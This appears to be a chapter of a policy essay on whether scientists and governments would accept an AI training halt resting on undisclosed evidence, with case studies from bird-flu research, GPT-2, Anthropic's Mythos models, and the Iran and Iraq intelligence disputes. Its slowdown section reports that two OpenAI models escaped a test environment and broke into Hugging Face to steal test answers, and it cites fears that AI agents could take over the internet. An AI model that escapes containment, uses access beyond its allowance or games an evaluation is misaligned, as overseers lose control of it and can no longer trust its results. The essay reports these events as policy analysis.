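More than 80 security specialists asked the US government to lift the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although few of them can have seen the government's evidence. After a halt order, governments and journalists would ask AI researchers whether the finding behind the order was credible, and most would have to answer without seeing the test results. Scientists learn to distrust results that nobody else can reproduce, so whoever issues the order can't count on their support. Biologists faced a similar dispute more than a decade ago, and AI researchers have had several since.

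### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals through the air. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Fouchier caused some of the alarm about this work himself. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

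The teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board's members mainly feared someone would make a weapon, and thought this risk outweighed the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that scientists had no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission.

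A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. They still disagreed with the board. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes them as defending the work's safety and importance, and pausing because of the "intense public debate". They extended the pause and ended it after a year. Evidently, scientists will sometimes stop work over a danger they think others exaggerate. But they gave up fairly little, because the pause covered a narrow class of H5N1 experiments and they could decide when to resume. A developer ordered to stop a frontier training run would have far more at stake and no say in when the halt ended.

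Meanwhile, the board's advice was losing support. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread. At the end of March, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

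One reason was that the work now looked less dangerous than it had in December. The published version of Fouchier's paper reported that none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had died. The other reason was that the board had always meant to let people with a legitimate need, such as health officials tracking the virus, see the details, and there was no workable way to do this. Ken Berns, a board member, explained in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency was willing to run one.

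An issuer planning to show hazardous test results to selected foreign scientists could have the same problem. It would need to decide who is entitled to see the results and who will deliver them before it has any to share.

The new information also divided the previously unanimous board. Six members read the revised paper and still thought it too dangerous to publish in full. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), a retired judge's account, compares the disputants to the blind men in a Buddhist parable who each touch one part of an elephant and quarrel about what the animal is like. Two years after the vote, there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

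### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. The company released only a version less than a tenth that size, saying people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Many researchers objected that OpenAI had given journalists a frightening story and denied scientists the means to test it. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility.

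OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already available. The last stage of the release therefore added little danger.

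The outcome does not show that the caution was foolish. OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it was unsure of the risk. Machine-written spam also did become common once much stronger models became available. But critics remembered GPT-2 as a model that OpenAI had called too dangerous to release and that then did no visible harm. Anthropic made a similar claim seven years later, with much better evidence.

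### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before other developers had comparable models. Nobody had ordered Anthropic to withhold the model, and it went on training new ones. The case resembles a halt on undisclosed evidence only in that Anthropic asked other experts to believe in a danger that most of them could not check.

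Anthropic's own staff supplied the technical evidence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described several flaws in detail, including one that had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on known flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

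Carlini and colleagues withheld almost everything else. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify" and tried to compensate. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic was paying the contractors, and nothing indicates that the 198 reports were a random sample of the thousands it claimed.

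For some of the secret flaws, Carlini and colleagues also published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the document, readers can repeat the computation to confirm that the text has not changed since April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

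A hash lets outsiders catch a company that invents its evidence afterwards, but until the company publishes the details, they can't tell whether the flaw is serious or even real. A software flaw becomes mostly harmless after users install the repair, so its discoverer can eventually publish the details. A recipe for a virus stays dangerous, so an issuer that published a hash of one might never be able to reveal the original.

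### What outsiders confirmed and doubted

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was able to test the model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

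Several well-known researchers thought Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos was overblown. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic* that the model had been tested with a protection called sandboxing turned off, that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the improvement over recent models was incremental. He felt that "to a certain degree" the public had been "played". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the reaction as "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX's *Mythos Drama*.

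Cal Newport, a computer scientist, wrote in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that it was hard to know how much better the model was at finding flaws because Anthropic had kept it private. The company had published results for one test, on which the score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%. He considered this solid progress but not a frightening leap.

Marcus and Newport cited an attempted replication by AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis when AISLE tested them on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE told the models which parts of the code to examine and hinted at what to look for. Recognising a flaw in a marked passage is much easier than finding it in a whole program. The Decoder's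 *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* concluded that AISLE's test and another like it cast doubt on whether only Mythos could do such work, but did not dispute how well it performed.

The sceptics' best evidence came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A Mythos scan of its code found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, who knew the code better than Anthropic did, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He cautioned that this was only one project. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find.

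By June there was enough public evidence to settle part of the argument. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models write exploits, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had looked at results for an early, weaker version, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

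Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much usage. The doubters therefore had a reasonable case about finding flaws, although Anthropic was right about exploits.

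The dispute narrowed without anyone publishing the secret flaws, because outsiders could run the model and researchers built harder tests. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that when the UK institute tested a newer version in May, that version took over the simulated network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete. An issuer might therefore persuade more scientists by letting a few outside laboratories test a model than by releasing alarming examples. Outside testing would be harder with an unfinished model that the developer regards as its most valuable secret.

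Later events did not persuade everyone. When Anthropic released a version with safeguards in June, Marcus remarked in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended and that the model was suddenly no longer too dangerous to sell. The absence of disaster is weak evidence against the warning, which had given defenders two months to repair their software. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how curl enrolled that autumn in a free Anthropic service that scans important programs for flaws. Although curl's leader distrusts the company's claims, the project can still accept its help, at least when doing so requires almost nothing of it.

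### The slowdown calls of 2026

In July the warnings widened from one model to the pace of the whole industry. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. This claim did not depend on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

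On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development, but they did not ask for a pause. Their reason was that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison later counted 1,324.

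OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign but said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an interview quoted by ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), he said any slowdown had to avoid feeling like "regulatory capture", where an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, or like collusion among the leading companies.

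Support also came from state lawmakers, who have no AI models to sell. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published by the New York State Assembly on 3 September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws called the recent incidents a warning shot and urged the companies to coordinate.

The most detailed plan came nine days later, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind about slowing down. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states, though few expected China to join. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the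 entire internet. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX also endorsed a possible slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Even the companies most worried about AI may therefore not welcome a halt order.

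### Were the companies serving themselves?

When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing what many expected to be the largest share sale in history. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that the company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Critics suspected that frightening claims were a form of advertising, since a model that could bring down the internet must be a very powerful product. *Against Credulous AI Hype* recommends reading everything a company publishes with a new model with that possibility in mind. Critics also suspected that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that it could freeze the existing ranking of companies.

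Some critics thought Amodei was sincere but still objected. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei believed what he wrote, but argued that every proposal would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf wanted the government to write the rules. Anthropic had drawn a similar reaction in June when it suggested a global pause, but Tham (2026), in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, warned readers against dismissing the company's evidence because of its finances.

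In the companies' defence, they were asking for limits on themselves. In June Anthropic had proposed compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that these rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Small start-ups would be exempt, whereas a company trying to keep out new competitors would normally want burdensome rules for everybody.

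The defence is weaker than it looks, however, because a limit on everyone hurts the leader less than it hurts a company trying to catch up. The details of Anthropic's proposals also drew criticism. After a draft bill by the company leaked in October, Mowshowitz, who had welcomed the employees' petition, judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). In Anthropic's favour, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described voluntary steps the company had taken without waiting for its rivals, including work with outside evaluators.

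The earlier reasoning about an issuer's false alarms also applies to company warnings. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a danger at 10% and expects a company to warn of a real danger 90% of the time. If the company would also issue the warning 60% of the time when there is no danger, because it helps sales, the warning raises the researcher's estimate only to 14%. If false warnings were expensive enough to reduce that 60% to 10%, the estimate would rise to 50%. Critics therefore had good reason to look closely at what the slowdown would cost Anthropic, although even a self-interested warning is some evidence of danger.

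### Which doubts would disclosure remove?

Disclosure works best against the complaint that nobody can replicate the finding. Newport's uncertainty came from not having the model, and independent tests later resolved much of it. Disclosing only the conclusions, or a few chosen examples, would not have resolved it. AISLE could work on Anthropic's published examples, but readers could learn little from the results about how the models compared at finding flaws unaided.

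Scientists' suspicion of the claimant's motives would lessen but not disappear. Once other laboratories have measured an ability, what the company stood to gain by announcing it hardly matters. But the company still decides which evidence to release. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding this about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An international issuer would have no models to sell, though scientists might suspect it of the same selectiveness if its leading members had AI industries to protect. Proof that a model is dangerous also would not show that a halt was fairly designed, which was Karpf's main concern.

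People who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm have a different complaint, which is about past warnings, and evidence about a new model can address it only for that model. Sacks spoke of a pattern of strong claims from AI companies. To address this complaint, an issuer would have to publish the evidence behind its earlier warnings once that became safe, including the warnings that were wrong. Anthropic's hashes are a step towards this because they commit the company in advance. But an issuer giving its first order would have no earlier warnings to revisit, and scientists would probably judge it by the AI companies' record.

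Scientists would still disagree about the threat itself even if all the evidence were disclosed. The six dissenters on the biosecurity board had the same manuscripts as the twelve members who outvoted them. Tests can show that a model takes over a weakly defended network, but whether criminals could do serious damage with it depends on how good real defences are and how fast people fix their software. In the compliance model, disclosure can therefore bring estimates of q closer together without reducing disagreement about L, the loss if training continues.

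Surveys confirm that AI researchers start with very different views of the danger. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Eminent scientists outside the companies also make danger claims. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, five Nobel laureates and the world's two most cited scientists signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. Commercial motives can't easily explain their concern, but they were judging a future technology, and undisclosed evidence about a particular model could not confirm or refute that judgment.

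There is more agreement on the principle of halting. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought developers should pause "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The survey is small and dates from 2023, and the question covered only dangers already detected. No survey seems to cover whether AI researchers would accept a detection they were not allowed to check.

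## When do states defy restrictions imposed on secret grounds?

A government that doubts a trigger finding can let the training continue, while scientists who doubt it can only argue about it. The disputes over Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research and Iraq's supposed arsenal before the 2003 war show how governments behave when they can't check the evidence against a country. Both resemble a training halt because international officials had to judge a hidden and dangerous technology partly from intelligence that a few governments supplied. But each dispute concerned a single accused country, while a halt could bind every country with enough AI chips.

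### The documents Iran could not keep

In 2005 the United States began showing the IAEA some documents that seemed to describe secret Iranian research on uranium conversion, tests of high explosives, and changes to the part of a missile that carries the warhead. Together, these looked like work on a nuclear weapon. The IAEA called the research the "alleged studies". In August 2007 it agreed on a work plan with Iran, under which Iran would see the documents and then give its assessment of them.

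The governments that supplied the documents limited what the IAEA could give Iran. In its report of 26 May 2008, the agency acknowledged that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. Inspectors showed the pages on a screen instead.

RIA Novosti's *Iran denounces new IAEA report on nuclear program* (2008) records that Iran rejected the report the next day. On 5 June its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, made the lack of copies a central complaint in a speech to the agency's Board of Governors. According to Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008), he said that Iran had seen just 86 pages and that its experts had spent three days taking notes from the slides because the United States had refused permission for copies. He called every page a forgery and said the originals would have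 made this easy to prove. He also asked whether an accusing state has the right to tell the agency how and when to use its material.

Soltanieh's procedural complaint was reasonable, and the head of the agency partly agreed. Three days earlier, ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, had said that releasing the documents that would not help anyone build a weapon "would clearly help the Agency in its investigations". But he also told the board that Iran had withheld documents, access to people and any substantive explanation. Iran had been able to reply without copies, since by Soltanieh's own account it had sent more than 200 pages.

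Iran repeated the complaint that September in a formal commentary on the agency's next report. The IAEA circulated the commentary to all member states as *INFCIRC/737* (2008). Some outsiders found the argument persuasive. The journalist Gareth Porter stressed that the agency had not verified the documents and was not free to share them, and he suspected that political pressure explained its harder line. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, backed the request that the suppliers let Iran have the documents.

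This sympathy changed few votes in the Security Council. On 3 March 2008, a week after inspectors had shown some of the material to IAEA member states, the Council tightened its sanctions on Iran by 14 votes to none, with Indonesia abstaining. Brazil and Turkey did vote against a tougher round in 2010, but they had just negotiated their own nuclear fuel deal with Iran and wanted to give it a chance.

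Secrecy also did not cause Iran's main act of defiance, which was to keep enriching uranium after the Council ordered it to stop. Security Council Report's *UN IAEA Documents* lists an IAEA report of 23 May 2007 that found Iran had not complied. That was three months before the work plan promised Iran access to the documents. The enrichment was not secret either, because inspectors were visiting the plant. The withheld copies gave Iran a better argument for a policy it already had. They may have done more harm to the investigation, where Iran could claim that it had answered everything it was allowed to read.

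The agency's suspicions later proved largely right. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003. Yet Iran had demanded the evidence as insistently as an innocent country would have. If a developer or its government demands the evidence behind a halt, other states will therefore learn very little from the demand about whether the model is dangerous.

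### What Iraq did to American credibility

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to persuade the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and drawings of mobile laboratories, and told the Council that every statement was "backed up by sources, solid sources". Its members could not question those sources. The claim about the laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. Some intelligence officers already doubted his reliability, but the Council was not told.

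Inspectors discredited a different claim because they had the documents behind it. The United States had given the IAEA papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. About a month later, on 7 March, ElBaradei told the Council that they were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, tested secret intelligence by visiting the places it pointed to. He said after the invasion that his inspectors had found something at only three of the suggested sites they visited, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

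The UN Security Council never authorised the 2003 invasion of Iraq. France, Germany and Russia opposed it, and the United States, Britain and Spain dropped their draft resolution when they could not find enough votes. Turkey, a NATO ally, did not let American troops invade from its territory. Dozens of other governments supported the invasion on the same evidence. The governments that refused did not break an order, since the Council had not given one. The closest equivalent under a training halt would be a third country declining to punish a state that kept training.

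After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. In a Pew Research Center poll in early 2004, about four in five French respondents and more than two-thirds of Germans thought American and British leaders had lied about the weapons rather than been misinformed. In the earlier model, these respondents had raised their estimate of f, the false alarm rate, and attributed the increase to bad faith.

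The damage from the intelligence failure over Iraq lasted and spread to other governments' claims. In August 2013 the British government asked parliament to support military action against Syria for using chemical weapons, and published a summary of its intelligence. The House of Commons refused by 285 votes to 272. Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged during the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, although party politics and weariness with war also influenced the vote. In February 2022, when US Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned the Security Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, he acknowledged that people doubted him because of earlier intelligence failures. The warning was correct, but French intelligence, among others, had not expected a full invasion.

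Iraq's example probably helped Iran too. A charge of forgery sounded less far-fetched in 2008 than it would have before the Niger documents.

The 2003 invasion let investigators search Iraq and prove the intelligence wrong. A successful training halt allows no such test. A false alarm might therefore never cause a collapse in trust like the one that followed the invasion, but governments that remember Iraq could also go on distrusting the secret evidence.

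### Do foreign restrictions make people more defiant?

Political scientists have tested whether restrictions imposed from abroad increase domestic support for defiance, an effect called nationalist backlash. In 2015 the European Union decided that shops must label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) found that the decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. The paper also reports a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents became willing to make concessions only when a key strategic ally imposed a complete boycott.

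The labelling rule was a mild measure with public grounds, so people can react defiantly even when nothing is hidden. The exception combined a heavy cost with a sender that Israelis depended on and saw as a friend. An issuer led by a country's main rival would not have that relationship with the country.

Russians, by contrast, did not rally round their government when told about Western sanctions. In two surveys for *Economic sanctions and public opinion* (2019), Timothy Frye gave some respondents information about the sanctions and compared their answers with those of others. The information made some groups less supportive of the Russian government, and it reduced support for the countries imposing the sanctions. An issuer might therefore become unpopular in a country without strengthening the government there, and a government that claims its people would never forgive it for obeying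 may be exaggerating.

Frye also found that people responded more strongly to the reason for the sanctions, Russia's annexation of Crimea, than to the sanctions themselves. This suggests that explaining a restriction does not always make it more acceptable. Many Russians approved of the annexation, so the reason for the sanctions reminded them of something they were proud of. A country that is proud of its leading AI company might react the same way to detailed proof of how powerful the company's new model is.

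Governments can also decide how much foreign criticism their citizens hear. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2019) studies foreign pressure over human rights in China, where state media suppress some criticism and publicise the rest. It argues that the authorities publicise criticism that they can present as a rival's attempt to hurt the country, and that such criticism can leave citizens more satisfied with human rights at home. Anger in the state press may therefore show only that officials wanted people to be angry.

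None of these three studies separates the effect of secrecy from that of foreign origin, because the grounds for the restriction or criticism were public in all of them. The American experiments on secret operations cannot separate the two either, because people were judging their own government. A study of training halts would need four groups, pairing a national or foreign issuer with published or withheld evidence. Suppose withholding the evidence lowered approval of a national issuer by 0.4 points. If it also lowered approval of a foreign issuer by 0.4, the effects of secrecy and foreignness would simply add up. If it lowered approval of the foreign issuer by 1.0, each would make the other worse. The second result seems more likely if people expect outsiders to be biased, as Ståhl and colleagues argue.

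### The political cost of obeying

Politicians can easily present a restriction as an attack when it helps a rival and nobody can check the grounds for it. Everyone can see that the rival has a motive because it gains from the restriction, but the evidence for an innocent explanation is secret. A politician who calls the halt economic warfare therefore can't be refuted publicly, and a minister who defends it has to ask voters to trust a foreign power.

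The compliance condition from earlier can include this cost. Let B be the political price that a leader pays at home for obeying. The leader then complies if

qL + s ≥ C + B

In the earlier example, the danger would cost the country 100 and halting costs it 40. Suppose that B is 70 because the press calls the halt a gift to a rival. If the issuer shows the leader all the evidence in confidence, q rises to 1, meaning the leader is certain that the danger is real. But voters still haven't seen the evidence, so B stays at 70 and the leader needs a penalty of 10 before obeying. If publishing the evidence would reduce B to 20, the leader would comply without any penalty.

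Confidential briefings can therefore remove a government's own doubts without enabling it to explain its decision at home. If the council in MIRI's draft invited South Korea's government to see the evidence for a pause, the president and ministers might be convinced but still be unable to tell the National Assembly why.

Threats can make the problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that every 10 points of threatened penalty also raise B by 5 because the threat looks like bullying. The issuer must then threaten 20 points to have the effect of 10. Israel's reaction to the labelling rule suggests that B can rise after a foreign restriction, while Frye's results suggest that it may not rise much.

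B also depends partly on the leader. A leader who wants to comply can describe the halt as a joint safety measure and keep it out of the headlines. One who has already decided to refuse can stir up the anger and then cite it as the reason for refusing. To tell these situations apart, an issuer would need independent polling from before the government's campaign began.

### How allies responded to the June order

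Foreign governments could not defy the US order of 12 June against Anthropic's models. Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so officials in Paris or Delhi could not restore it themselves. Their reactions are evidence of how acceptable the order was, but little evidence of whether they would have obeyed one that required something of them.

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that such models raise "serious cybersecurity concerns" but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026), *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). At the G7 summit in Evian the following week, French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger, but criticised a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday (2026)).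 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access to American models (DW (2026), *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*).

Other governments tried to negotiate. Keir Starmer's British government spent a weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one (Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had lost access without notice. Macron led talks on letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

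Few of these governments complained publicly about the undisclosed evidence. They mostly accepted that the models might be dangerous, but objected that Washington had treated allies like adversaries. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the different treatment of non-US users.

Secrecy made that grievance worse. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, complained of "opaque reasoning" and of motives hard to interpret after Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. He thought it plausible that officials had wanted to block Fable for everyone, Americans included. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* likewise saw no deliberate attempt to cut Europe off. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told Anthropic privately that he wanted the models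 offline. He could have said so publicly on the first day without revealing anything about the jailbreak, and allies would then have had less reason to think the order was aimed at them.

The first public explanations of the shutdown came from people who preferred the worse interpretation. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and nationalist politicians such as Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders joined the calls for European AI. Shamir also cites a dissenter, Finnish MEP Aura Salla, who argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. All of them had political reasons to speak, so their statements are poor evidence of what European voters thought. In mid-July, US official Jacob Helberg was still explaining that the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth (2026), in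 *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*).

The more lasting response was to look for other suppliers. Macron promised more money for French AI and warned, "We won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone could switch them off overnight. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, the columnist Alex Lo (2026) argued that the order drew the world's attention to China's open models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best of those models could already do most of what Fable did.

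If countries become less dependent on American AI, the United States will have less to threaten them with the next time it wants a halt, so s would fall in the compliance condition. This could be the largest compliance cost of the June order, but it is hard to measure because Europe was already trying to reduce its dependence before the order. The Commission had announced a package to support European technology earlier in June. Cooperation also survived. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists remained strong, and *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) notes that G7 leaders agreed at Evian to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models.

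### When China retaliated and when it only protested

China's conduct in the same months shows the difference between a protest and a countermeasure. On 22 June its commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities, and took government procurement measures against 46 US companies (MOFCOM, 2026). It was retaliating for the Pentagon's new list of "Chinese military companies", which kept some leading Chinese technology firms out of defence contracts (Associated Press, *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports*, 2026). The Pentagon gave reasons this time, but that evidently did not prevent retaliation when the measure hurt Chinese companies.

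A month later, the ministry responded to a US threat only with words. Some US officials wanted to investigate Chinese AI companies for allegedly training their models on the outputs of American ones. The ministry said such accusations lacked "factual and legal grounds" and called them a typical form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The reply raised both the missing evidence and the rivalry, and each complaint makes the other sound more convincing. Better evidence probably would not have softened the reply, since sanctions would have harmed the same companies either way.

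Beijing's best-known reply came in September, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance and "serve no one's interests". Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, spread similar criticism abroad in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

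China's reply does not show that it rejected slowing down as such. Amodei's essay also said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and asked for measures to restrict China's progress. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the ministry's statement as an answer to that request. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), China was promoting international cooperation on AI at the same time, while refusing to treat it as a contest that China must not win. Much of the evidence behind the essay was public, including the attack on Hugging Face, so we learn more from the reply about rivalry than about secrecy. The reply also did not defy a restriction, because China was under no order to slow down.

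Lundgren and Tallberg found that the Chinese public prefers national AI rules. That preference could help China's government justify refusing a halt demanded by other countries, but it doesn't show that people would be angry if the government agreed to stop.

### Washington's refusal

The US government also rejected the September calls, even though it had plenty of evidence. Its agencies had tested leading models, and the warning came from American companies. President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and "frankly, I want to keep it that way". He added that "whoever wins AI, wins", and said "very negative forces" were behind the growing opposition to AI.

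Trump gave two reasons for refusing, and disclosing the evidence might affect only one of them. He doubted the danger, saying that people were stoking fears of things that would not happen, and good evidence could in principle change his mind. But he also expected China to catch up if American companies slowed down, and proof about an American model would not change that concern. Iran, too, had strong reasons to continue that were unrelated to who could see the documents. European judges who resisted the UN's al-Qaeda list had no comparable stake in the outcome, and secrecy mattered much more to them.

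Even advocates of a slowdown set conditions about China. On 6 December Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that both should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of one were very low. He described a more realistic course in which controls on chip exports and a crackdown on copying American models would slow China enough that democracies could slow their own development (International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026)). Officials in Beijing would see that plan as a restriction that helps a rival.

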